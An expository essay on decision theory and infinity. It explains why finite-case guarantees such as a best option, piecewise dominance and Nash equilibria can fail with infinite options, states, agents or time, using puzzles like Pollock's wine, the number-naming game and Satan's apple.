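# Results about rational agents that hold in finite settings and fail in infinite ones

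## What finite choice problems guarantee

Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and wants, mostly deals with finite problems. The standard problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) has finitely many possible actions, finitely many states of the world and finite utilities (numbers for how good an outcome is). For such problems, theorists have proved that a best option exists, that an agent loses nothing by discarding an option that another one beats whatever happens, that free information never hurts, and that a best long-run policy exists. Each of these results can fail when something in the problem becomes infinite. For example, if the options have utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, there is no best option, because every option is worse than the next.

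Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer (2025) argue in *To infinity and beyond* that infinite settings deserve attention even though the real world is finite. They argue that a game theory result that holds only for a finite number of players may depend on an edge effect or a special starting condition, so a small disturbance could overturn it. A result that also holds in the infinite case is to that extent more robust.

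### One decision table

Suppose someone is about to go for a long walk and it may rain. The walker's options are the complete courses of action open to them. The states are the possible conditions of the world that the walker does not control, here rain and no rain. An option and a state together determine an outcome, such as getting wet. The walker's preferences rank options and outcomes. Theorists normally require preferences to be complete (of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). Utilities are numbers that represent this ranking.

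The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10. The expected utility of an option is its average utility, with each state weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. The table below includes a second offer, a flask of tea, which adds 2 to the utility in the rain and 1 in dry weather. Each row is an option and also a profile, which is a complete pattern of answers to the separate offers.

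| Option | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and tea | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Umbrella, no tea | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tea, no umbrella | 2 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. If 4, 2 and 8 replace the original 5, 0 and 10, the three outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home now has a higher expected utility than taking it, 4.4 against 4. So a utility of 5 must mean more than that the outcome ranks second. In the usual interpretation, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in 1944, a utility halfway between 0 and 10 means that the walker is indifferent between staying dry but carrying the umbrella for certain and a fair coin toss between getting wet and staying dry with free hands.

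The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes and the lotteries over them. If an agent's preferences among the lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, then the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Continuity requires that, for any outcome ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change their ranking.

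One option statewise dominates another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. An agent can then rank the two without using probabilities or calculating expected utility. Umbrella and tea statewise dominates umbrella alone, because it is better both in the rain (7 against 5) and in the dry (6 against 5). It does not statewise dominate tea alone, because on a dry day the walker does better without an umbrella to carry (11 against 6).

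One answer to an offer piecewise dominates another if it is better however the agent answers all the other offers. Judged by expected utility, taking the umbrella piecewise dominates leaving it, because it gives 6.6 rather than 5.6 if the walker has tea and 5 rather than 4 if the walker doesn't. Taking the tea also piecewise dominates refusing it, and combining the two dominant answers gives the best row of the table.

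This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) prove in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that with finitely many options, a rational agent must pick an option that contains the piecewise dominant answer. Some option has the highest utility, and it must include the tea, since adding the tea to an option without it would improve that option. The proof depends on its first step, that a best option exists. That step fails in their puzzle of Satan's apple, which offers infinitely many slices.

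### Four facts about finite sets

A finite set of numbers has a maximum. If we go through the set and keep the largest number so far, the number we have at the end is the maximum. The same procedure finds a best option in any finite set that an agent ranks completely and transitively.

A finite sum is the same however its terms are grouped or ordered. Finitely many swaps of neighbours turn any order into any other, and no swap changes the total. Reordering an infinite sum can change its total. Added in the order written, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … comes to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, but the same terms can be reordered to add up to 10. One adds positive terms until the running total passes 10, then negative terms until it drops below 10, and so on. This can continue forever because the positive terms alone add up to more than any finite amount, and the negative terms do the same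 in the other direction. The overshoots shrink towards zero because the terms do, so the total converges to 10. Riemann's rearrangement theorem shows that the terms can be reordered to add up to any real number. But if the positive terms in an infinite sum have a finite sum by themselves, and the negative terms do too, every order gives the same total.

A finite chain of choices has a last step, so an agent can plan backwards, settling the final choice first and then the one before it. The philosopher James Thomson imagined a case with no last step. Someone switches a lamp on in the first minute, off in the next half minute, on in the next quarter minute, and so on, so that infinitely many switchings fit into two minutes. This description does not settle whether the lamp is on at the end, because no switching was the final one.

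The fourth fact is that a finite set cannot be matched one to one with a proper part of itself, meaning a part that leaves something out. If one member is removed from a set of n, only n − 1 remain, too few to give each of the n a different partner. The whole numbers can be matched with their squares, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on, even though most whole numbers are not squares. Richard Dedekind defined an infinite set as one that can be matched with a proper part of itself. The same property lets Hilbert's Hotel, which has infinitely many rooms and a guest in every one, always take another guest. Each current guest moves up one room, which leaves room 1 empty.

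### Five places where infinity can enter

A decision problem can be infinite in one respect and finite in all the others, so it helps to keep the respects apart.

- The options. In a puzzle that John Pollock published in 1983, a bottle of wine keeps improving for as long as it stays shut. Whatever hour the owner picks for opening it, a later hour would be better, and never opening it is worst of all. There is no uncertainty here and only one person.
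- The states of the world. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. That may take one toss, or two, or any other number, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Infinitely many states need not cause trouble by themselves. A bet that pays one dollar if the number of tosses is even wins with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and an agent can price it like any other bet.
- The size of the utilities. Blaise Pascal argued for cultivating belief in God on the ground that salvation has infinite value, so that any positive probability of it, however small, gives belief an infinite expected utility. An objection due to Antony Duff and Alan Hájek is that every option with some chance of ending in belief then has infinite expected utility too, and the theory can no longer tell the options apart. A milder case is unbounded utility: every outcome has a finite utility, but for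 every number some outcome has a utility greater than it. The St. Petersburg gamble combines unbounded utility with the endless coin tosses.
- The number of people. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, separate infinite value in a single bearer, as in Pascal's case, from infinitely many bearers whose separate values are all finite. Give each of infinitely many people a welfare of 1, then raise every one of them to 2. Everyone has gained, but the total was infinite before and is infinite after.
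- The number of time steps or successors. Let a day in Heaven be worth 1 and a day in Hell −1. Someone who alternates for ever, starting in Heaven, has a running total of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which never settles. A second person also goes to Hell for a single day at a time, but the stay in Heaven before each such day keeps growing: one day, then two, then three. That looks far better. Yet each life contains infinitely many days of both kinds, so the days match up one to one, Heaven with Heaven and Hell with Hell, and a rule that looks only at which days a life contains must call the two lives equal. An agent that builds a successor, which builds another in turn, makes an endless chain of the same form.

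### Near-best options and infinite sums of probabilities

When a set of options has no maximum, its supremum can often be used instead. The supremum is the least value that no option exceeds, whether or not any option reaches it. If the available utilities are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, the supremum is 1 and no option reaches it. The real numbers have no gaps, so every set of utilities with an upper bound has a supremum. The whole numbers have no upper bound, so they have no supremum among the real numbers.

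An option is epsilon-optimal if its utility is within a chosen small amount, epsilon, of the supremum. In the series just given, the seventh option has utility 127/128, which is epsilon-optimal for an epsilon of 0.01. For an epsilon of 0.001, the agent must go to the tenth. Wherever a supremum exists, there is an epsilon-optimal option for every positive epsilon. If there were none for some epsilon, no option's utility would exceed the supremum minus epsilon, so the supremum would not be the least value that no option exceeds. But the agent never has a reason to stop at one epsilon rather than a smaller one.

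If two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Applying this rule repeatedly extends it to any finite number of mutually exclusive events, but not to infinitely many. Countable additivity is the further assumption that the rule also holds for infinitely many such events if they can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. For example, if a fair coin is tossed forever, the first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ. By countable additivity, the probability that heads ever comes up is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

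Mathematicians mostly take countable additivity for granted, but Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it rules out a lottery with one ticket for every whole number in which all tickets are equally likely to win. If each ticket has probability 0, the probability that some ticket wins is also 0. If each has the same positive probability, the sum exceeds 1. De Finetti required only finite additivity. Standard results then fail, including the strong law of large numbers, by which the average of more and more independent trials settles down to its expected value. The ordinary axioms of choice under uncertainty do not settle whether an agent's probabilities must be countably additive. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives those probabilities from the agent's preferences, but guarantees only that they are finitely additive.

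### When an infinite set still has a maximum

A best option can exist even when there are infinitely many options. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A utility function is continuous if it has no jumps, so that a small enough change in the option makes only a small change in its utility. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Compactness and Compactification*, calls compact sets "almost finite". Roughly, every infinite sequence of points in a compact set has an infinite subsequence that closes in on a point in the set. This can fail in other sets because a sequence may run off towards infinity or close in on a point outside the set. The Heine–Borel theorem states that a set of numbers, or of points in a finite-dimensional space, is compact exactly when it is bounded and includes all of its boundary points.

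The guarantee of a best option can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and each number x has utility x. If both endpoints are available, the best option is 1. If only 1 is removed, there is no best option, because for any remaining x, the number halfway between x and 1 is available and better. For example, 0.995 is better than 0.99, and 0.9975 is better than 0.995. The supremum of the utilities is still 1, and the options 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approach it, but no available option reaches it.

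Tao's proof sketch starts with a sequence of options whose utilities approach the supremum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to an available option. By continuity, that option's utility equals the supremum, so the option is best. Restoring the endpoint does not guarantee a best option if the utility jumps there. If option 1 has utility 0 and every other option x still has utility x, the set is compact but has no best option.

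Pollock's wine has this second defect. Adding "never" to the possible opening times as a point at infinity, which mathematicians call a compactification, ensures that every sequence of ever later times has a limit. But opening the wine later is always better, while never opening it is the worst choice of all. Paul Bartha, John Barker and Hájek named this pattern "discontinuity at infinity", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on infinity.

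Compactness has a counterpart in logic that extends some finite theorems to the infinite case. The compactness theorem of propositional logic states that infinitely many formulae can all be true together if every finite selection of them can. Gonczarowski and colleagues apply it to records of choices, where each entry lists a finite menu and the item the agent picked. A finite record fits some complete and transitive preference exactly when it contains no cycle, such as A picked over B, B over C and C over A. For an infinite record with no cycles, they write the requirements on the preference as infinitely many formulae, each about two or three items. Any finite selection of these formulae involves finitely many items, so the finite theorem implies that they can be true together, and compactness extends this to the whole set.

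Other theorems hold only in a weaker form in infinite settings. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite record of purchases that passes a certain consistency test fits a utility function that is continuous and concave (the utility of an average of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities). Philip Reny showed in 2015 that an infinite record that passes the test still fits a utility function, but the function need not be concave or continuous. Without continuity, the extreme value theorem no longer applies.

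## Choices with no best option

The simplest puzzles about infinite options involve a single decision. Pollock's EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever, is an example if the owner must choose now which year to open it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). This version sets aside the further problem of deciding afresh each year. Let the wine be worth 1 after one year, 2 after two years and so on, and 0 if nobody ever drinks it. Whichever year the owner chooses, the next would be better, and never opening the wine is worse than opening it in any year.

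Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar offer, in which God lets a person live for any finite time they choose. If a longer life is always better, no lifespan is best. People who always prefer a longer life could still value the extra years differently. One person might value n years at n/(n + 100), so that 100 years are worth 0.5, 900 years 0.9 and 9,900 years 0.99. The value rises with every added year but never reaches 1. Another might value n years at n, so that the thousandth year adds as much as the first and the value has no upper limit.

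*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a number-naming game in which an immortal player tells a powerful being any whole number and receives that much utility. The being also compensates the player for the time and effort of naming the number, so neither is a reason to stop at a smaller one. For any number the player names, a larger one would have given more utility, so no choice is best.

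Another LessWrong post, *The Number Choosing Game*, includes a version with coins. The player starts with 100 units of utility and decides in advance how many times to toss a fair coin. Each heads triples the player's utility, and a single tails reduces it to zero. Each additional toss therefore multiplies the expected utility by 1.5. Ten tosses have an expected utility of more than 5,700, although the player has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping anything. Every finite number of tosses has a lower expected utility than the next, but a player who commits to tossing forever will, with probability 1, end up with nothing.

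### The same problem with bounded utility

These puzzles can arise even when utilities have an upper bound. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* gives an example in which the player names any real number r above 0 and receives a utility of 1 − r. Whatever r the player names, r/2 would have given more. The supremum of the utilities is 1, but no option reaches it.

A reader of the post found a version with only two outcomes. The player names a whole number n, then goes to Hell with probability 1/n and otherwise to Heaven. If Heaven is worth 1 and Hell 0, naming n has an expected utility of 1 − 1/n, which keeps rising as n grows. An agent could escape the problem by ignoring differences between very small chances of Hell, but this would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which imply that a smaller chance of the worse outcome is always better.

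### An argument that every choice is irrational

These cases support a short argument:

1. A choice is rational only if no available option is better.
2. In the number-naming game, every available option is worse than some other available option.
3. So every choice in the game is irrational.

Many philosophers find the conclusion hard to accept, because it implies that players are irrational whatever they do. To avoid it, they must either show that the game has an option with no better alternative or deny that rationality requires choosing one.

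The *Naturalism* post uses the limits of physical agents to argue that a best option exists. In an hour of thought, a person can consider only finitely many next steps, such as picking a stopping point, thinking for another hour or committing to a random rule. If the laws of nature govern the person, each step leads to final results with certain probabilities, so each has an expected utility and at least one is best. The best policy that a given mind could carry out would reach a number close to the largest that the mind can specify. The post relates this limit to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how long a machine with a given number of states can run before it halts. No algorithm computes all of these numbers, so there may be a best policy that the person has no way to find.

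This may help a physical player, but it does not solve the game as described. The post accepts that a being with unlimited computing power would still have infinitely many options and no solution. *The Number Choosing Game* is explicitly about such beings, who can name any finite number without penalty. It claims only that the laws of logic do not guarantee that a perfectly rational agent exists.

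Choosing at random does not produce a best option either. A reader of the *Naturalism* post suggested writing down a 1 and then tossing a coin, adding a 0 for every heads and stopping at the first tails. The number's expected value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 + …, which is infinite because the terms keep growing. But following the same procedure and then adding 1 to the result does better however the coins fall. In the game that pays 1 − r, an ordinary lottery over values of r has expected utility below 1, so naming a small enough r beats it.

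The remaining requirement is to choose an option that no other option beats. One critic objected that *The Number Choosing Game* equates rationality with maximising utility and then describes a case with no maximum, so its conclusion follows from the definition alone. This is a fair objection to the requirement, but some much weaker norms also rule out every choice.

Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, defends two such norms. The "no worst" norm forbids an option that every other available option beats, unless it is the only one available. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed. Suppose that naming 1,000 is permissible. By independence, it stays permissible if the player can no longer name anything smaller. But 1,000 is then the worst number available, so the "no worst" norm forbids it. The same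 reasoning excludes every other number. Anyone who thinks the player may name some number must therefore reject at least one of these norms, as well as the requirement to choose the best option.

Rubio applies this structure to God's choice of which world to create. If there is no best world, and God exists necessarily and cannot act irrationally or immorally, the norms imply that no world is possible. Rubio concludes that believers in such a God should deny that any norms limit which world God may create.

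### Dilemmas, rankings and good enough

Some philosophers accept that when no option is best, every choice is irrational. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* attributes this view to Roy Sorensen. On this view, the number-naming game is a rational dilemma, a situation in which an agent cannot avoid irrationality. The number-choosing post similarly concludes that the game allows an endless series of ever more rational players but no perfectly rational one. A critic replied that a rational player would mark the problem as unsolvable and move on, as people do with an optimisation problem whose solutions have no upper limit. The post's author answered that the player would still have to name a number.

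Calling every choice irrational gives the same verdict on a player who names 2 and a player who names a billion. The second player did far better and gave up nothing to do so, and a useful theory should distinguish the two. The follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, concludes more modestly that anyone who wants to assume a perfectly rational agent must first show that the problems in question allow one. It is enough to show that there are finitely many options with finite utilities.

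For the lifespan case with no ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues rank the choices without saying which is rational. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, asking for three is better still, and so on. Naming a billion therefore ranks above naming 2, but the ranking provides no point at which to stop.

They also ask what would cause a person to request one lifespan rather than another. They compare the person to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will go to one rather than starve. The comparison explains how someone could pick without a deciding reason. But the ass has no better option than either bale, while a person who asks for 1,000 years can see that 1,001 would be better.

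A more permissive response is that the player may choose an option because it is good enough, even though a better one is available. Writers often call this satisficing. Tucker lists Pollock, David Schmidtz, Michael Slote and Bruce Langtry among the philosophers who think that a person offered any level of well-being may rationally choose some arbitrarily high level.

Tucker argues that "satisficing" is a misleading label for choices in the number-naming game. A player may want as much utility as possible and settle for less only because there is no maximum. A satisficer in Tucker's strict sense wants only a sufficient amount, for its own sake, and would take it even if a best option were available. So the game does not support satisficing in ordinary problems that do have a best option.

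Rubio objects that a fixed standard of "good enough" fails in some cases it should handle. Suppose the standard is 77 units of utility and each dollar is worth one unit. The agent receives a blank cheque on an account that holds exactly $77. The bank tracks every fraction of a cent and refuses any cheque that would empty the account, so the agent can write any amount from $0 up to, but not including, $77. No option meets the standard, and the usual fallback of choosing the best option fails because there is none. Changing the standard does not help, because the same problem arises with an account of the matching size.

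### When near-best options help

Epsilon-optimality works well for Rubio's cheque. The supremum is 77, so an agent who writes $76.99 gives up less than a cent compared with any other amount. In the game that pays 1 − r, an agent who names 0.001 gives up less than 0.001 compared with any alternative. One reader of the *Naturalism* post was content to name 1 divided by the Busy Beaver number of Graham's number, though Graham's number alone is far too large to write out.

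Accepting an epsilon-optimal option is consistent with the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing options can lower the supremum but never raise it, so an option within epsilon of the supremum stays within epsilon as long as it remains available. However, the agent must give up the "no worst" norm. Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and the available utilities run from 0.995 up to, but not including, 1. The worst option is epsilon-optimal, so the agent may choose it. This seems acceptable, because no other option would improve on it by as much as 0.005.

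When utilities have no upper bound, no option is epsilon-optimal, however large epsilon is. If n years of life are worth n, then for any lifespan and any epsilon, some longer lifespan is better by more than epsilon. Asking for a trillion years gets someone no closer to an upper limit than asking for one, because there is no limit. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore accept "pick a large number" as a rough guideline when utility is bounded. When utility grows linearly, they think the advice makes sense only relative to an arbitrary threshold.

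Changing the scale does not solve the problem. A reader of the *Naturalism* post proposed valuing one day of life at 1, two days at 1.5, three days at 1.75 and so on, with immortality at 2. This keeps longer lives above shorter ones and makes the supremum finite. But as another reader pointed out, an even chance of one day or three days is now worth 1.375, less than the 1.5 for two days, while on the straight-line scale the two are equally good. The new scale therefore changes the person's attitude to risk. So whether a near-best lifespan exists depends on how the person would rank gambles over lifespans, even though the choice itself involves no gamble.

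### Games with no equilibrium

In a game, the best choice for one player depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

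The theorem does not extend to games with infinitely many actions. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, with nothing changing hands in a tie. If the highest number allowed is 100, both naming 100 is an equilibrium. If there is no limit, there is no equilibrium, because whatever numbers the players name, at least one of them has not won and could have won by naming a larger number.

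Allowing mixed strategies does not create an equilibrium if they are countably additive. The probabilities that a player gives to the whole numbers then add up to 1, so the chance that the player names a number above N becomes as small as we like when N is large enough. The opponent can name N + 1 and win with a probability as close to 1 as they like. Each player can therefore get an expected payoff as close to 1 as they like against any mixed strategy. In an equilibrium, both players would have to be getting 1, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to 0.

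There is no approximate equilibrium either. A player has a near-best reply to any given strategy of the opponent, but no two strategies are near-best replies to each other, because in any pair at least one player gets 0 or less and could gain almost 1 by switching. Bounded utility helped with the cheque but does not help here, since all payoffs already lie between −1 and 1.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2025), in *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies*, propose dropping the requirement that mixed strategies be countably additive. They prove that if mixed strategies need only be finitely additive, every game with bounded utilities has an equilibrium, however many players and actions it has. The proof takes larger and larger finite versions of the game and uses Nash's theorem to find an equilibrium in each. Because the finitely additive probabilities form a compact set,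 these equilibria have a limit point in that set, which the proof shows is an equilibrium of the original game.

The same method gives a single agent a best option whenever utility is bounded. In the game with payoff 1 − r, a finitely additive lottery can assign probability 1 to r being below 0.1, probability 1 to r being below 0.01, and so on for every positive number. Its expected utility is 1, although every r the player could name gives less than 1.

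In the game of naming the larger number, the corresponding strategy gives probability 0 to each whole number and probability 1 to exceeding any given whole number. This is hard to see as advice to a player, who must still name a particular number. Mathematicians can treat the strategy as choosing a new point beyond all the whole numbers, but the game's description contains no such point. Khan and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that the new points may be better thought of as having been in the model all along.

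Another drawback is that when both players use this strategy, the first player's expected payoff depends on the order of averaging. If we fix the first player's number and average over the second player's, the second player wins with probability 1 whatever the fixed number is, so the first player's expected payoff is −1. If we instead fix the second player's number and average over the first player's, the first player's expected payoff is 1. With countably additive strategies and bounded payoffs like these, both orders would give the same answer.

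The two players' strategies therefore do not determine who wins. Khan and colleagues show this in a version of the game that also gives each player a bonus that rises with the player's own number but stays below 1. The equilibrium payoffs can be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, depending on which player, if either, has the larger top number in the finite games that approach the infinite one. The losing player cannot gain by switching to a particular whole number, because the opponent's number would exceed it with probability 1 and the bonus would be smaller. Determining the payoffs requires a joint probability for the two players' choices, which the separate strategies do not supply.

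## Dominance applied one choice at a time

In a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She eats whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many slices, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns utilities to the outcomes. Slice 1 is half the apple and has utility 1/2, slice 2 is half of what remains and has utility 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple has utility 1. Expulsion subtracts 10. Eve therefore gets 0 if she takes nothing and 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes every slice.

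Satan advises Eve to think about one slice at a time, starting with slice 1. If she takes only finitely many of the others, adding slice 1 still leaves a finite number, so she stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, God will expel her whether or not she takes slice 1. Either way, taking slice 1 is better by 1/2 than refusing it, so taking it piecewise dominates refusing it. The same reasoning applies to every other slice, so Eve takes them all and ends up with −9.

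Satan is right that Eve does better to take each slice, whatever other slices she takes, because no single slice makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. This could not hold for a finite apple. If God expelled Eve for taking more than 100 slices out of 1,000, taking a slice would be worse when she took exactly 100 others, because it would get her expelled.

### From single slices to the whole apple

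With finitely many offers, an agent can safely follow piecewise dominance. Whatever profile it starts from, it can change its answers one at a time to the dominant ones. Each change improves the profile, and after finitely many changes every answer is dominant. The final profile is therefore better than the initial one.

If Eve starts with no slices and adds them in order, her utility rises to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. Each added slice is an improvement, but there is no last slice, so the proof shows only that taking the first n slices is better than taking the first n − 1. It does not cover the profile in which she takes every slice.

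The proof in the umbrella example relied on a best profile, and Eve has none. Piecewise dominance is a sound guide whenever a best profile exists, even if there are infinitely many offers. For example, if there were no penalty, taking the whole apple would be the best profile, with utility 1, and the proof would work.

If Eve must decide about all the slices at once, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should compare complete sets of choices. Taking nothing is better than taking everything, and taking the first million slices is better still. These comparisons don't settle how many slices she should take, but they rule out taking every slice, as Satan advises.

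Eve's case is an example of what Bartha, Barker and Hájek call discontinuity at infinity. As Eve adds slices in order, her profiles approach the one in which she takes everything, and their utilities approach 1. But the utility of taking everything is −9, so utility drops by 10 at the limit.

This makes Eve vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for each swap and ends up with what they started with. Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue against cyclical preferences, but Eve's preferences are transitive. Suppose she is initially due to take every slice. She would pay 1 to switch to taking none, which is better by 9. She would then pay 1/4 to add slice 1, 1/8 to add slice 2, and so on, always half of what the slice is worth to her. After infinitely many swaps, she is again due to take every slice and has paid 1.5 in total.

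Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that such examples show that money pump arguments are invalid, unless binding or a better account of deliberation can rescue Eve. It may be enough to give up only the infinite money pump arguments, because a person with cyclical preferences is back at the start after a few swaps, while Eve loses only if she completes an endless series.

### Offers that arrive one after another

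In the sequential version, Satan offers slice 1, then slice 2 half a minute later, slice 3 a quarter of a minute after that, and so on, so Eve has answered every offer within a minute of the first. Whether she should take a given slice depends partly on what she expects to do later.

Two other puzzles in Arntzenius and colleagues show what happens when someone forgets this. In Trumped, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, with the days he has already earned postponed. God repeats the offer every day. Each deal looks good, so the man accepts every one and never leaves Hell.

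In Rouble Trouble, a bank makes a man infinitely many offers between 12:00 and 1:00. Each time, it gives him ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. Each offer he accepts leaves him nine roubles richer, yet at 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on. Like the man in the earlier example, he judges each offer as if it were the only one. If he is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he will burn every rouble he gets, so the first offer is worth nothing to him.

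Eve does not make this mistake. In Satan's argument, taking the current slice is better whatever she does later. But the argument holds her later choices fixed, and she should hold them fixed only if her current choice does not affect them.

Suppose first that Eve can bind herself before the first offer, for example by committing irrevocably to take the first million slices and no more. She then has many good plans and no best one, much as in the all-at-once version. The commitment has to be extremely reliable, as Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues. If Eve kept even a one in ten million chance of taking each later slice, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

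Now suppose she cannot bind herself, but her choices influence one another. If taking slice 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, then taking it gives her −9 and refusing it gives her 0. She should refuse, and Satan's argument fails because her later choices depend on this one.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek model Eve as unsure what she will do. As she deliberates, she raises or lowers her probability of taking each slice according to whether taking or refusing it has the higher expected utility. Suppose refusing a slice ends the offers. If she gives each later slice a probability of 0.9, the probability that she takes them all is 0, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and so on shrinks towards zero. The current slice then looks safe, and her probability of taking it rises. If the probabilities instead approach 1 quickly, as in 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so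 on, then after enough slices she is almost sure never to stop, so refusing looks better and her probability of taking the next one falls.

They prove that this deliberation comes to rest only when every probability is 0 or 1. This is little help to Eve, because one of the resting points is certainty that she will take everything, even though refusing the current slice would then be far better. It counts as a resting point because the model's updating rule never changes a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

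In the third case, Eve is sure that no choice of hers affects any later one. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she must then take every slice, which gets her expelled. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because when slice 1,000,001 arrives, she can drop the plan, and taking the slice is better than refusing it. She can foresee all of this from the beginning but cannot prevent it.

They do not think this makes Eve irrational. They also reject the view that each choice was rational but the whole series was not, because people face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole series would give her no reason to refuse any particular slice. In a related case, Fred says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every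 time. If Fred could have formed an intention at the start that made "1" more likely, they count his failure to do so as irrational, but otherwise they think he did nothing wrong.

The third case assumes that a single person's decisions don't affect what they decide a moment later, which is odd because they normally do. The assumption is easier to accept when the decisions are divided among many people.

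### One adviser for each slice

Arntzenius and colleagues therefore replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one slice at the same time. They all care only about Eve, so they have no conflict of interest. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others decide, and taking slice 37 gives Eve a little more apple whatever they do, so adviser 37 takes it. The others reason in the same way, and God expels Eve even though each adviser has done the best they could.

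This verdict relies on causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they would bring about. Evidential decision theory ranks each option by what the agent should expect on learning that they had chosen it. If adviser 37 is sure that all the advisers think alike, refusing the slice is evidence that everyone refuses, which gives Eve 0, while taking it is evidence that everyone takes one, which gives her −9. An evidential decision theorist would therefore refuse. Arntzenius and his colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

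An evidential decision theorist would refuse a slice only if refusing were very strong evidence that other advisers would refuse too. Suppose that refusing lowers adviser 37's estimate of each other adviser's chance of taking a slice from 0.9 to 0.1, with the chances independent. The probability that infinitely many advisers take their slices is still 1, so an evidential decision theorist would take slice 37.

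Game theorists have found the same conflict between individual and joint choice. Voorneveld's *The possibility of impossible stairways* shows that when countably many players all receive the same payoff, that payoff can be lowest when everyone plays a dominant strategy. A working-paper version, *The possibility of impossible stairways and greener grass*, describes games in which the best outcome occurs if everyone chooses a weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

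In one such game, infinitely many players each say yes or no. Everyone receives 1 if only finitely many say yes, and 0 if only finitely many say no. If infinitely many say yes and infinitely many say no, player 1's yes adds 1/4 to everyone's payoff, player 2's adds 1/8, and so on. A single player's switch from no to yes never lowers anyone's payoff and sometimes raises it. But everyone gets 0 if all the players say yes, compared with 1 if they all say no.

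Eve's advisers have an equilibrium, although it is a bad one. *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* (Rachmilevitch, 2013) explains that a similar game, which Bezalel Peleg published in 1969, has none. Each player chooses 0 or 1. A player who chooses 1 gains 1 if only finitely many players do so, and loses 1 otherwise. A player who chooses 0 always gets 0.

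If the players choose at random, independently of one another, then the probability that infinitely many choose 1 is either 0 or 1. This follows from Kolmogorov's zero-one law, because changing finitely many choices cannot alter whether infinitely many players chose 1. If the probability is 0, everyone does best to choose 1, and then infinitely many do. If it is 1, everyone does best to choose 0, and then nobody chooses 1. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no equilibrium, and the same argument rules out approximate equilibria. Eve's advisers avoid the contradiction because another slice is still worth having after she has lost the Garden.

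Rachmilevitch also describes a variant in which the payoff from choosing 1 falls as more players choose it. It has no exact equilibrium, but if the first m players choose 1 and everyone else chooses 0, nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. The same idea works for Eve's advisers, given Meacham's slice sizes. If they all ignore gains below 0.001, the first nine take their slices and the rest refuse, since slice 10 is worth only 1/1,024. Eve stays in the Garden and eats 511/512 of the apple. Strict maximisers would not pass up these small gains, and ignoring small gains would not help if every slice were worth 1.

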